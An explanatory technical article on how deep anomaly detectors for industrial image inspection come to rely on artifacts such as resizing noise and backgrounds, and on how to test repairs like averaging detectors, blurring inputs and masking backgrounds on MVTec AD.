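# Removing artifact reliance from deep anomaly detectors

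## How anomaly detectors come to score artifacts, and how to test a repair

An anomaly detector is a machine-learning model that trains mostly or only on normal examples and then gives each new input an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the input is. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Factories have many pictures of good parts, few of bad ones, and no complete list of possible defects, so they use anomaly detectors to find damaged parts.

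Anomaly detectors often base their scores on artifacts. An artifact is a feature of how people captured, processed or assembled the data, such as noise from resizing an image, the background, the lighting, a watermark, or a stretch of silence in a recording. A detector can flag a scratched part correctly even though much of the score came from an artifact. Researchers call a correct prediction made for an irrelevant reason a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Image classifiers do this too; one recognised horse photographs by their watermark. The problem goes unnoticed as long as the artifact stays the same. Errors start when the data change between training and use, which is called a distribution shift. For example, a factory might install new lamps over the conveyor belt or update its image software.

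Attempted repairs include averaging several detectors, blurring or cropping the input, varying the lighting during training, and retraining with human annotations. Judging these repairs requires some knowledge of how detectors compute their scores.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detectors keep the normal training images and measure how far a new image lies from the closest of them. If x is the new image and u₁, u₂ and so on are the training images, each written as a long list of pixel values, the score is

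s(x) = minⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

A nearest-neighbour detector subtracts each training image from the test image pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up, and the smallest total is the anomaly score. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a detector of this kind called D2Neighbors, which uses a soft minimum that blends the distances to several near neighbours. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) applies the same idea to features from a neural network that has already learned to classify ordinary photographs, and the score is the distance to the k nearest training images in that feature space.

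An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on normal images it should rebuild normal images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the score is the reconstruction error, where r(x) is the rebuilt image:

s(x) = ‖r(x) − x‖²

(The term "identity shortcut", which Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutBreaker*, use for an autoencoder that simply copies its input and so rebuilds anomalies well too, names a different problem from reliance on artifacts.)

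A deep one-class detector trains a network φ to send all normal images close to one point c in feature space, and scores a new image by its distance from that centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced, works on small regions instead of whole images. It passes every normal image through a pretrained network, reads out the features at each position in the middle layers, and stores these patch features in a memory bank. For a new image it finds the nearest stored patch to each patch φₖ(x), and the largest of those distances becomes the score:

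s(x) = maxₖ minᵢ ‖φₖ(x) − uᵢ‖

Here the uᵢ are stored patches. One odd patch is enough to make the whole image anomalous. Roth and colleagues used the middle layers because the last layers of such a network specialise in distinguishing everyday objects, which has little to do with finding scratches on metal. They also thinned the memory bank to a small subset that still covers the range of normal patches, and they adjusted the score for how rare the nearest stored patch is.

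### MVTec AD and the measures of success

Much of the evidence on these detectors comes from one benchmark, *MVTec AD*, which Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues at the company MVTec Software published in 2019. It has 15 product categories: ten objects, such as bottles, screws and zippers, and five textures, such as wood and carpet. The training images are all free of defects, while the test images include both good and defective items. Each defective test image comes with a ground-truth mask, a human annotation of which pixels belong to the defect. *MIAD* (2022), a paper on a newer inspection dataset, lists 3,629 training images, 467 normal test images and 1,258 defective ones in MVTec AD, with 73 types of defect.

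Researchers usually report one or more of three metrics. To see how they differ, suppose four defective images score 90, 80, 50 and 30, and six good images score 60, 40, 25, 25, 20 and 20.

AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every anomaly scores higher than every normal input. For example, four defective and six good images make 24 defective-good pairs. If the defective image scores higher in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875.

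The false negative rate is the share of real anomalies that the detector misses at its threshold. With the threshold at 45, the detector flags three of the four defective images and misses one, so its false negative rate is 25%. It also raises a false alarm on the good image that scored 60. The F1 score combines both kinds of error. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the misses and the false alarms. Here that is 6 / (6 + 1 + 1), or 0.75.

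Now suppose a software update takes 20 points off every score. The order of the images stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But only two defective images still clear 45, the false negative rate doubles to 50%, and F1 drops to 0.67. An evaluation that reports only AUROC would miss this failure, though anyone on the factory floor would see it. Scores fall roughly uniformly when an artifact that used to contribute to them disappears.

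### How an artifact gets into the score

Normal images alone carry no information about which differences matter. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that covers mostly supervised models, attributes much of the problem of shortcuts to loosely specified tasks. A shortcut is a model's use of a feature that is irrelevant to the task but correlates with the answer. In the survey's running example, a classifier that has to separate land birds from water birds receives pictures and labels but no statement of what makes a bird a water bird, so it can use the water in the background. An anomaly detector gets even less guidance, since it has neither labels nor examples of the defects, so any departure from the training images can count as an anomaly.

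Squared pixel distance can score faint noise as highly as a defect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a defect changes one percent of them by 0.5, it adds about 376 to the squared distance. Faint noise that shifts every value by 0.05, too little for most people to notice, also adds about 376.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* that the structure of the detectors is a larger cause of artifact reliance than the training data, and they explained each kind of detector separately. In kernel density estimation, a close relative of nearest-neighbour scoring, the distances between images with very many pixels all become similar. The score then approaches the plain distance from the average training image, so the ordinary grain of a wooden surface can outweigh the small holes that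 are the actual defect. Autoencoders fail when something normal is hard to reconstruct. In one bottle image, a large contamination in the middle was easier to reconstruct than fine, harmless detail around the edge, so the score came from the edge. More images of normal objects would not obviously fix either problem.

An artifact can enter through the model, if it gives too much weight to some harmless variation, or through data collection, if the normal images leave some harmless variation out. For example, if all the normal images come from one camera, that camera's peculiarities are part of "normal", and the detector may well flag images from a replacement camera. A repair aimed at one of these problems may not fix the other.

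### Two ways to shrink an image

Almost every image detector resizes its input, and resizing changes scores by a surprising amount. The MVTec AD photographs are large, but detectors commonly work at 224 by 224 pixels.

Nearest-neighbour resizing fills each pixel of the small image by copying the pixel closest to the matching position in the large image. If the image shrinks by a factor of five in each direction, only one pixel in 25 is kept. Antialiased resizing takes a weighted average of the source pixels around each matching position, which smooths away detail too fine for the small image to hold.

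If a row of source pixels alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, a very fine stripe, nearest-neighbour resizing that copies every fifth pixel also gives 0, 1, 0, 1. The resized image then shows a coarse, full-contrast stripe that was not on the object. Averaging each block of five pixels gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, a faint ripple. If the object shifts by one source pixel before the picture is taken, the nearest-neighbour output becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, so each pixel changes by 1, while each averaged pixel changes by 0.2. The squared difference is therefore 25 times as large under nearest-neighbour resizing.

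Nearest-neighbour resizing leaves a lot of high-frequency content, or rapid variation from one pixel to the next, in an image. In 2024 experiments, Kauffmann and colleagues developed D2Neighbors on images shrunk with the nearest-neighbour method in the software library OpenCV, then switched to an antialiased method, as a routine software update might do. Over the five product categories they kept for the analysis, average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the false negative rate rose from 4% to 26%. The new images were of better quality, but part of the anomaly score had come from the high frequencies. Removing them lowered the scores, so more defects fell below the threshold. The choice of method also affects published results. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the gap between their F1 figures for PatchCore and the original ones mainly to resizing.

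### Four tests of a repair

A repair can remove the artifact's effect on the score, reduce it, or move the detector's reliance to another artifact. Four tests help to distinguish these outcomes, but none is enough alone.

Most papers first run the repaired detector on the original benchmark. This is worth doing because it shows whether the repair damaged the detector's ability to find real defects, but it is nearly useless for telling whether the reliance on the artifact was removed, reduced or moved. The artifact appears in both the training and test images, so a detector that depends on it can still do very well. MVTec AD also leaves little room for improvement. PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% in 2021, and Tang and colleagues report 99.8% in 2026. The comparison is rough because the 2026 result is for one model covering all 15 categories and uses test-set counts that differ from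 the standard ones.

A more direct check is to change or remove the artifact, keep the threshold fixed, and measure performance again, as in the switch of resizing method. If the repaired detector scores the same parts the same way with and without the artifact, that is good evidence that the reliance has been removed. If performance still falls, but by less than before the repair, the reliance has been reduced. Varying the artifact in several steps is better than a single switch, since a detector may cope with a mild change in lighting but fail under a strong one. The change may also affect the defect itself. For example, antialiasing can soften a hairline scratch, so some of the lost performance would reflect a real loss of signal. The test also covers only the artifact that was changed, so a detector that now depends on something else can still pass.

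A heatmap shows how much each part of the input contributed to the anomaly score. Researchers compute heatmaps with methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the model to the pixels. Researchers need to recompute them after a repair, because the old ones describe the unrepaired model. Where ground-truth masks exist, researchers can compare the heatmaps with them numerically, as in the Clever Hans score, which subtracts the agreement between heatmap and mask from the AUROC. New heatmaps are the easiest way to get a first hint that the model's reliance has moved to another artifact, for example from the background to a shadow.

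A clean heatmap doesn't show that a detector ignores artifacts. The pixel heatmaps for D2Neighbors fell largely on the real defects, with a smaller share spread over the background, so a reader could have judged the detector sound. Kauffmann and colleagues found that the background share came mostly from high-frequency content only when they split the score by frequency as well as by position. A heatmap can't locate an artifact that is spread thinly over a whole image. Heatmaps also give only shares of a score and don't measure how many defects the detector will miss when conditions change. Showing that a repair has removed the reliance on an artifact therefore requires a test that changes the artifact.

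The remaining test is to vary an artifact that the repair did not target and compare how much detection suffers before and after the repair. Only this test of the four directly measures whether reliance has shifted to another artifact, and few evaluations include it. The reason to require it comes from research on image classifiers.

### The Whac-A-Mole problem

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when training data contain more than one shortcut. They tested classifiers and general-purpose vision models, but no anomaly detectors. For a controlled experiment, they built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which each picture has a car in the middle, a background scene behind it and an extra object on the right. The classifier has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training set, the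 background matches the car type 95% of the time (an alley behind a sedan, a forest road behind a truck). The extra object (a fire hydrant or a cow) also matches 95% of the time, independently of the background. Both shortcuts match the car type in about 90% of training pictures, and both fail to match in only 0.25%. In the test set, neither shortcut predicts the car type.

Li and colleagues then measured how far accuracy fell, compared with pictures distributed like the training data, when the background was unusual, when the object was unusual, and when both were. One repair they tried, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), puts extra training weight on the groups of pictures where the model does worst. It needs each picture to be labelled with the shortcut it contains.

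| Training method | Drop with unusual background | Drop with unusual object | Drop with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A team that knew only about the background shortcut would have judged the second row a success, because the team's chosen test improved from 15.3 to 4.2. But the penalty for an unusual object more than doubled. Three other methods that use shortcut labels showed the same pattern to varying degrees. With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO improved on all three measures, though it remained far from perfect.

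The effect also appeared outside the made-up dataset. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Li and colleagues found that stamping a similar watermark on test pictures raised a standard network's accuracy on the carton class by 30 points. Training on pictures with altered textures, a common way to make networks attend to shape, reduced reliance on texture but raised the watermark effect to 36 points. They explain that the altered pictures kept the watermark and sometimes made it stand out more. Their own method, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration and combines the outputs, lowered the penalty for every shortcut they measured, but it requires knowing the kinds of shortcut in advance.

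Removing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can make it worse on images where another shortcut is misleading. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simplified linear model, in which the real evidence and each shortcut add a fixed amount to a total when they point to the right answer and subtract it when they mislead. Suppose the real evidence is worth 3, the background 4 and a watermark 5. On a picture where only the watermark is misleading, the total is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, and the classifier is right. Without the background's contribution, the total is 3 − 5 = −2, and the classifier is wrong, because the background no longer helps offset the watermark. The same repair improves the worst case, where both shortcuts mislead, from 3 − 4 − 5 = −6 to −2. Alavi proves that in this model the worst case can never get worse as a repair covers more shortcuts.

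That fits UrbanCars quite well, because the drop with both cues unusual shrinks in the table under every repair, including the lopsided ones. Alavi also tested the account on bird photographs with two planted shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Making a network insensitive to the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. In a harsher test on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts, a repair that covered four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Alavi is the preprint's only author and discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so the proofs should be checked independently. How several shortcuts interact is still an open question. *MiMu* (2025) aims to mitigate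 several shortcuts at once in supervised transformer networks, not to eliminate them, and leaves the study of their interaction to future work.

No experiment in these three papers used an anomaly detector, so applying the lesson to detectors is an inference. It seems reasonable, because an anomaly score is often a sum of contributions too. Suppose resizing noise moves the scores of good parts up and down by as much as 15 points, so the operator has to set the threshold 15 points above their average. A lighting change that adds 10 points to every image then causes few false alarms. A repair removes the resizing noise, and the operator lowers the threshold to 5 points above the average to catch smaller defects. After the same lighting change, the detector now flags nearly every good part, although it is no more sensitive to lighting than before.

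Running the fourth test properly requires choosing which other artifacts to vary, and that choice is limited by what the people making it know. For a camera on a production line, obvious candidates are lighting, background, position, image compression and resizing. If a repaired detector stays steady when these are varied, that is evidence that its reliance has not moved to any of the five, but it may have moved to an artifact that nobody thought to vary.

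## Averaging detectors and blurring the input on MVTec AD

The first two repairs come from one research group, based mainly in Berlin. In 2020 Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the scores of three different anomaly detectors, hoping that their faults would partly cancel. In 2024 the same four authors and two colleagues tried a simpler repair, blurring every image before it reaches the detector. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) published the blurring work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The blurring figures below come from the 2024 preprint, and the journal version may differ in details.

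### Tracing a score back to the pixels

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues compared kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. To make heatmaps for all three with one method, they rewrote each detector as a network with up to three steps. The first step computes features, and only the deep model has it. The second measures squared distances to a reference, which is the training images for kernel density estimation, the reconstructed image for the autoencoder and a fixed centre for the deep model. The third pools many distances into one score, and only kernel density estimation needs it.

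Layer-wise relevance propagation runs these steps in reverse. It starts with the whole anomaly score and divides it up at each step until every pixel has a share. For kernel density estimation, the pooling step splits the score among the training images. If dⱼ is the squared distance to training image j, that image receives the fraction

exp(−γdⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(−γdᵢ)

where γ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. The distance step then splits each image's amount among the pixels in proportion to the squared difference at each pixel. An autoencoder has only one distance, so its heatmap is just the squared reconstruction error at every pixel. The deep model takes more work. Each feature passes its share back to the units in the layer below according to how much each unit contributed to it, and this repeats down to the pixels.

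Suppose a wooden board with a tiny hole differs from its nearest training image by 1 at the hole's one pixel and by 0.1 at each of 100 pixels of ordinary grain. The squared distance is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, so the grain accounts for half the score, although the hole would be a hundred times brighter on the heatmap than any grain pixel.

### The Clever Hans score

To compare heatmaps with the ground-truth masks in MVTec AD, Kauffmann and colleagues used cosine similarity, which treats the heatmap and the mask as two long lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap at all. They set negative heatmap values to zero first, then subtracted this agreement from the AUROC, with both on a scale to 100:

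Clever Hans score = AUROC − cosine similarity of heatmap and mask

A high score is bad because it means that a detector has a high AUROC but its heatmap misses the defect. The table lists some of the worst cases in the 2020 study, and its last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Detector | Category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Agreement with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
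| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |

The deep model on toothbrushes illustrates the problem the study investigated. Its AUROC of 96.4 looks good on its own, but little of its heatmap matched the defects.

Still, the Clever Hans score subtracts two quantities that are on different scales. Chance level is always 50 for AUROC, but for cosine similarity it depends on the size of the defect. A uniform heatmap, which carries no information, has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a mask that covers 1% of the image and 0.5 with a mask that covers 25%. A detector with an AUROC of 100 and a uniform heatmap would therefore get a Clever Hans score of 90 for the small defect and 50 for the large one. Categories with small defects will tend to look worse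 for this reason alone.

The measure also penalises some sound heatmaps. If the relevance falls evenly on a quarter of the defect's pixels, say along its edge, and nowhere else, the cosine similarity is only 0.5, even though the whole score came from the defect. A detector can also improve its Clever Hans score by detecting defects less well, since a lower AUROC reduces the difference. I would trust the two numbers more if they were reported side by side.

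### Why each detector scored the wrong pixels

With a Gaussian kernel, the score from kernel density estimation is

s(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)

Because the distances between such large images are all close to their average, the terms in the sum hardly differ from one another, and for small t, exp(t) is roughly 1 + t. With that approximation the logarithm and the exponentials drop out, and Kauffmann and colleagues arrive at

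s(x) ≈ ‖x − ū‖² + constant

where ū is the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images. Stripes of grain fall in different places on different boards, so they mostly wash out of the average, and the grain of any new board counts as a difference from it.

If an autoencoder's reconstruction does not resemble a normal image, the reconstruction error has little to do with what is wrong with the input. The 2020 study shows this on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with artificial corruptions. One corruption turns the white interior of a digit black and leaves only an outline. The autoencoder detected every such image, but its heatmap showed only the contour, not the change of colour inside.

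The deep one-class model used features from VGG-16, a network pretrained to classify photographs. The weights, thresholds and pooling steps of such a network enlarge some differences between images and flatten others. This helps a classifier ignore harmless variation, but it almost certainly also flattens some of the differences a defect could produce. On an image of an open zipper, most of the model's anomaly score came from the border between the fabric and the white background. The deep model also had an advantage in tuning, because Kauffmann and colleagues set one of its parameters using a validation set that contained some anomalies, but tuned the other two detectors on normal images only.

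They blame the detectors' structure more than the data because three detectors went wrong in three different ways on the same images. This convincingly explains which irrelevant pixels enter the score, but it doesn't explain the high AUROC. If grain dominated the score and good and defective boards had the same kind of grain, kernel density estimation would rank the boards more or less at random, but it reached an AUROC of 94.7.

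*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), a survey led by Lukas Ruff, who also co-wrote the 2020 study, discusses the same wood example. It attributes the high AUROC to a spurious correlation in the test set between the detector's reaction to the stripes and the presence of a defect. The two explanations are compatible, because the detector's structure makes it sensitive to grain and the correlation in the test set means that this sensitivity raises the AUROC.

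### The average of three detectors

Since the three detectors had different weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues combined them. The raw scores have different units, so they first rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the normal training images, and then took the plain mean:

s(x) = ⅓ (z_KDE + z_auto + z_deep)

Averaging the detectors' scores adds one more pooling step, so relevance propagation still works. Each score has a weight of one third, and the three heatmaps combine with the same weights.

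Over all 15 categories, the deep model alone had a higher AUROC than the averaged detector. The averaged detector had a lower Clever Hans score, and Kauffmann and colleagues ranked it first when considering both measures together. They described its heatmaps as still fairly far from the masks, though the heatmaps covered a wider range of features and overlapped the defects more often.

That ranking is weaker than it sounds because the Clever Hans score already includes the AUROC, so part of the improvement may simply be worse detection. If averaging lowered the AUROC by ten points and left the heatmaps just as good, the Clever Hans score would improve by ten points. The average also gave the three detectors equal weight despite large differences in performance. Averaged over the 15 categories, the AUROC was 87.9 for the deep model, 63.6 for kernel density estimation and 63.1 for the autoencoder.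 On carpet, the two weaker detectors scored 34.8 and 36.8, well below chance, which means they tended to give good carpets higher scores than defective ones.

Averaging weakens any response that comes from only one detector, whether the cause is an artifact or a defect. Suppose a change in lighting raises the deep model's standardized score by 3 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The average rises by only 1, as intended. But a thin scratch that raises only the deep model's score by 3 also raises the average by only 1, so the system may now miss it. Averaging helps when the detectors respond to the same defects but to different artifacts. If all three respond to an artifact, as they might to a large change in brightness, the average rises too.

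Kauffmann and colleagues expected the wider spread of evidence to make the average generalise better, but they did not test this by changing an artifact and measuring the result. The heatmaps suggest that averaging somewhat reduced the reliance on irrelevant pixels, but it is unknown whether this would reduce errors in a factory. The individual detectors are also dated. The best detectors now have near-perfect AUROC on MVTec AD, so a fix that lowers it by several points would be hard to justify.

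### A sideways blur on wood

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* also describes a fix for its wood example, similar to the later blur layer. The grain in the wood images runs vertically. The fix replaces the Gaussian kernel with a Mahalanobis kernel, which has the same effect as blurring each image horizontally before computing distances. This blur smears narrow vertical stripes into their neighbours and should leave stains and holes mostly visible.

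Ruff's team then recomputed the heatmaps. Average cosine similarity with the masks rose from 0.34 to 0.38, and AUROC fell from 94.7 to 87. They consider the lower AUROC a more realistic estimate of performance on new boards, because the detector no longer benefits from the correlation with the stripes.

That explanation may be right, but the blur may also have weakened the defects, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Testing on a set of boards in which grain and defects were unrelated would settle the question. The example also shows the problem with the Clever Hans score, which improved from 60.7 to 49 even though 7.7 of those 11.7 points came from worse detection.

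### How faint noise comes to dominate a distance

The 2024 work started from D2Neighbors, the nearest-neighbour detector that works directly on pixel values. Its soft minimum over N training images is

s(x) = −(1/γ) log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²) ]

This is the kernel density score plus a constant. Kauffmann and colleagues chose γ for each category so that the effective number of training images contributing to a score averaged a quarter of the training set, for example, about 50 out of 200.

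An example with invented numbers shows how less noise can make a detector miss a defect. If noise makes each of an image's 150,528 values differ by 0.1 from the nearest training image, it adds about 1,505 to the squared distance. A defect that changes 1,200 values by 0.8 adds 768. A good part then scores 1,505 and a defective part scores 2,273, ignoring the small overlap between noise and defect. With a threshold of 1,600, the detector flags the defective part and passes the good one.

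If better image software halves the noise, so that each value differs by 0.05, the noise adds only 376 and the defective part scores 1,144. The detector then misses the defect, even though it is as visible as before.

AUROC would still be perfect, and an operator who noticed the change could lower the threshold to 500 and catch the defect again. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge this kind of fix, but they wanted a detector whose scores stay stable, because otherwise someone would have to repeat the fix for every system built on the detector and every time conditions change.

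The 2020 Clever Hans score would not reveal this reliance on noise. Noise supplies about two-thirds of the defective part's anomaly score, but only a tiny amount at each pixel, and cosine similarity depends mostly on the few large values on the defect. The heatmap and the mask in this example would have a cosine similarity of about 0.985, so a detector with a perfect AUROC would get a Clever Hans score below 2 out of 100.

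### Splitting the distance by frequency

To split the score by frequency, Kauffmann and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform. It rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, which range from slow changes across the whole image to rapid flicker between neighbouring pixels. It preserves squared distances. If vₖ is the k-th wave pattern, then

‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))²

For example, suppose two pixels differ from the training image by 0.6 and 0.2. Summed over the pixels, the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. The transform splits this into a part for what the two differences have in common, (0.6 + 0.2)²/2 = 0.32, and a part for the contrast between them, (0.6 − 0.2)²/2 = 0.08, which also add up to 0.40.

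Kauffmann and colleagues put the transform and its inverse in front of the detector. The two cancel, so the scores don't change, but relevance propagation now passes through the frequencies on its way to the pixels and assigns a share of the score to each combination of pixel and frequency.

The real defects showed up mostly in the middle frequencies. In the high frequencies, the score came from the rim of the bottle, the printed text on the capsule, specks on the pill, stripes in the wood and toothbrush bristles, none of which normally indicates a defect. Artifacts also appeared in the low frequencies.

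Antialiased resizing removes these high frequencies, which is why D2Neighbors performed so much worse with it. The loss varied widely between products. F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.67 for wood, where the grain covers the whole image, but only from 0.92 to 0.91 for pills.

The way a detector adds up the differences also matters. D2Neighbors squares them (the ℓ2 version). Kauffmann and colleagues also tried plain absolute differences (ℓ1) and fourth powers (ℓ4). In the invented example above, these choices change how much of the defective part's score is noise:

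| Version | Noise adds | Defect adds | Noise as share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, absolute differences | 15,053 | 960 | 94% |
| ℓ2, squares | 1,505 | 768 | 66% |
| ℓ4, fourth powers | 15 | 492 | 3% |

Higher powers favour a few large differences over many small ones. As expected, after the switch in resizing, F1 fell most for ℓ1, from 0.93 to 0.74, and least for ℓ4, from 0.91 to 0.83. On capsules, which lie on a finely textured surface, F1 for the ℓ1 version fell from 0.91 to 0.45. But the ℓ4 version lost more than the invented example would suggest, so faint, even noise can't be the only cause. On toothbrushes, F1 for the ℓ4 version fell from 0.90 to 0.75, perhaps because antialiasing weakens thin bristles, including the bent ones that are the defect.

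The F1 of PatchCore, which compares features of small patches instead of pixels, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Most of the drop came from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the bent bristles became too faint to get through the pretrained network.

### The blur layer

Kauffmann and colleagues repair the detector by adding a layer that applies a Gaussian blur to the input over a window of 11 by 11 pixels. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with more weight near the centre. They add the layer before training, so it blurs the training images and every later image in the same way. The table shows average F1 over five product categories.

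| Detector | No blur, original resizing | No blur, antialiased | Blur, original resizing | Blur, antialiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, ℓ2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With the blur, no detector's F1 fell by more than 0.01 when the resizing changed, and three of the four scored slightly higher than without the blur even under the original resizing. The preprint gives no false negative rate for the blurred detectors, but an average F1 of 0.93 limits it to about 13%. Plain D2Neighbors had a false negative rate of 26% after the change, so the blur at least halved it.

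Blurring the input nearly removes the reliance on this one artifact for these five products. It works better here than averaging and adds almost no overhead. It is less clear how well it works for other artifacts or products.

### What the blur test leaves open

Kauffmann and colleagues kept only bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood because D2Neighbors reached an F1 of about 0.9 or better on them. That choice makes sense for studying why a simple detector does surprisingly well, but it is a poor basis for judging a repair in general, especially for PatchCore, which also does well on the other ten products, including screws, carpets, grids and zippers.

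F1 scores run high on MVTec AD because 1,258 of its 1,725 test images show a defect. A system that flagged every image would score 0.84. The share of defective images varies between categories, so this is only a rough baseline for the five. After the change in resizing, plain D2Neighbors scored below it at 0.80, and PatchCore scored about the same at 0.85. This high baseline also casts doubt on the selection. In the 2020 study, kernel density estimation, which uses nearly the same distances as D2Neighbors, had an AUROC of only 56.2 on capsules. The two studies prepared their detectors differently, but an F1 of 0.91 on capsules is probably due in large part to the high share of defective images.

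A more basic worry is that the blur removes high frequencies, as does the antialiasing used in the test. After an 11 by 11 blur, the two versions of an image are nearly identical, so they get nearly identical scores. The experiment is useful for confirming that the blur is strong enough, but the detector was almost certain to pass.

The comparison also lacks an obvious control, a detector trained and tested on antialiased images with no blur. If that detector matched the blurred one, resizing images properly and consistently would be enough. The control matters most for PatchCore, whose F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.97 with blurring even without any change in conditions. Kauffmann and colleagues suspect that blurred images pass through the pretrained network more cleanly. Ordinary preprocessing can produce gains of this size. In *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection*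 (2025), a few choices, including how to normalise the images and whether to preserve their proportions, raised an average detection score from 91.22 to 96.34. The measure is different, but a five-point gain is weak evidence that an artifact has been removed.

Blurring could also erase real defects. A plain 11 by 11 average, which is cruder than the Gaussian version, turns a long scratch one pixel wide that differs from its surroundings by 0.8 into a band 11 pixels wide that differs by about 0.07. The scratch's contribution to the squared distance shrinks to one eleventh, while that of independent pixel noise shrinks to 1/121, so the scratch stands out more against the noise. It stands out much less against slower variation, such as the shading of a board or a slight shift in its position, because the blur leaves that variation almost intact. A single-pixel defect shrinks as much as the noise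 does, so it stands out no more against it than before.

The five categories show no such loss. With the blur, PatchCore's F1 on toothbrushes was 1.00 under the original resizing and 0.98 after the change, although bent bristles are about as thin as defects in these images get. But this is only one category, and shrinking an image to 224 pixels across removes its finest defects before the blur is applied. *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that the resolution must suit the sizes of the defects in a dataset, or small ones disappear in downsampling. The same should apply to the width of a blur.

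The resizing experiment only reduced the noise. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the Berlin institute where several of the authors work, reports that extra noise can also cause a detector to fail. In the invented example, doubling the noise to 0.2 per value would add about 6,021 to every score, and the detector would flag every good part. A blur should help in this case too, since it averages out fine noise, but the experiment doesn't test this.

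Kauffmann and colleagues published anomaly detection heatmaps only for D2Neighbors without the blur, and they inferred PatchCore's reliance on high frequencies from its loss in F1. Heatmaps for the blurred detectors would have been useful because the original ones also showed artifacts in the low frequencies, which a blur preserves. With the high frequencies gone, those artifacts may make up a larger share of the score. For example, if a new lamp brightens every pixel by the same amount, the blurred image brightens by that amount too. The preprint includes no test with different lighting.

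## Cropping borders and masking backgrounds

A blur changes every pixel in the same way, whether it shows the product or the table underneath. When an artifact appears in a known place, engineers can instead exclude that area from the anomaly score, so that dust on the table or a shadow at the edge of the frame no longer affects the result.

Systems can exclude the border or background of a photograph in four ways. Centre cropping removes the outer strip before the network computes any features. Alternatively, the network processes the whole photograph and the software discards the scores near the border. Some systems mask the background during both training and testing, so that the detector learns only what the product looks like. Others mask only the finished score map, which holds one anomaly score for each small region of the image. Masking the score map removes the background's own scores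 but not its influence on neighbouring scores, because each feature in a deep network draws on a wide area of the image.

### The errors a mask could prevent

PatchCore scores an image by its most anomalous patch, so one speck on the table can determine the score. Suppose the most anomalous patch on a good part scores 2, a typical defect scores 3, and a speck beside the good part scores 3.5. The detector then ranks the good part as more anomalous than the defective one. Masking the background lowers the good part's score to 2 and corrects the order.

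Roth and colleagues examined every mistake that one version of PatchCore made on MVTec AD. With the threshold that gave the best F1, it misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images, 19 of them false alarms and 23 missed defects. Background variation caused some of the false alarms, but most came from changes that an annotator could reasonably have called defects or from variation in the product itself that resembled a defect.

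If most of the 19 false alarms had other causes, the background can account for at most nine. A perfect mask would then cut total errors from 42 to 33 at best, and the false alarm rate on good images from 4.1% to 2.1%. Masking may also indirectly reduce missed defects. In many of the missed images, PatchCore found the defect but scored it too low. With fewer background peaks on good images, an operator could lower the threshold and catch some of these.

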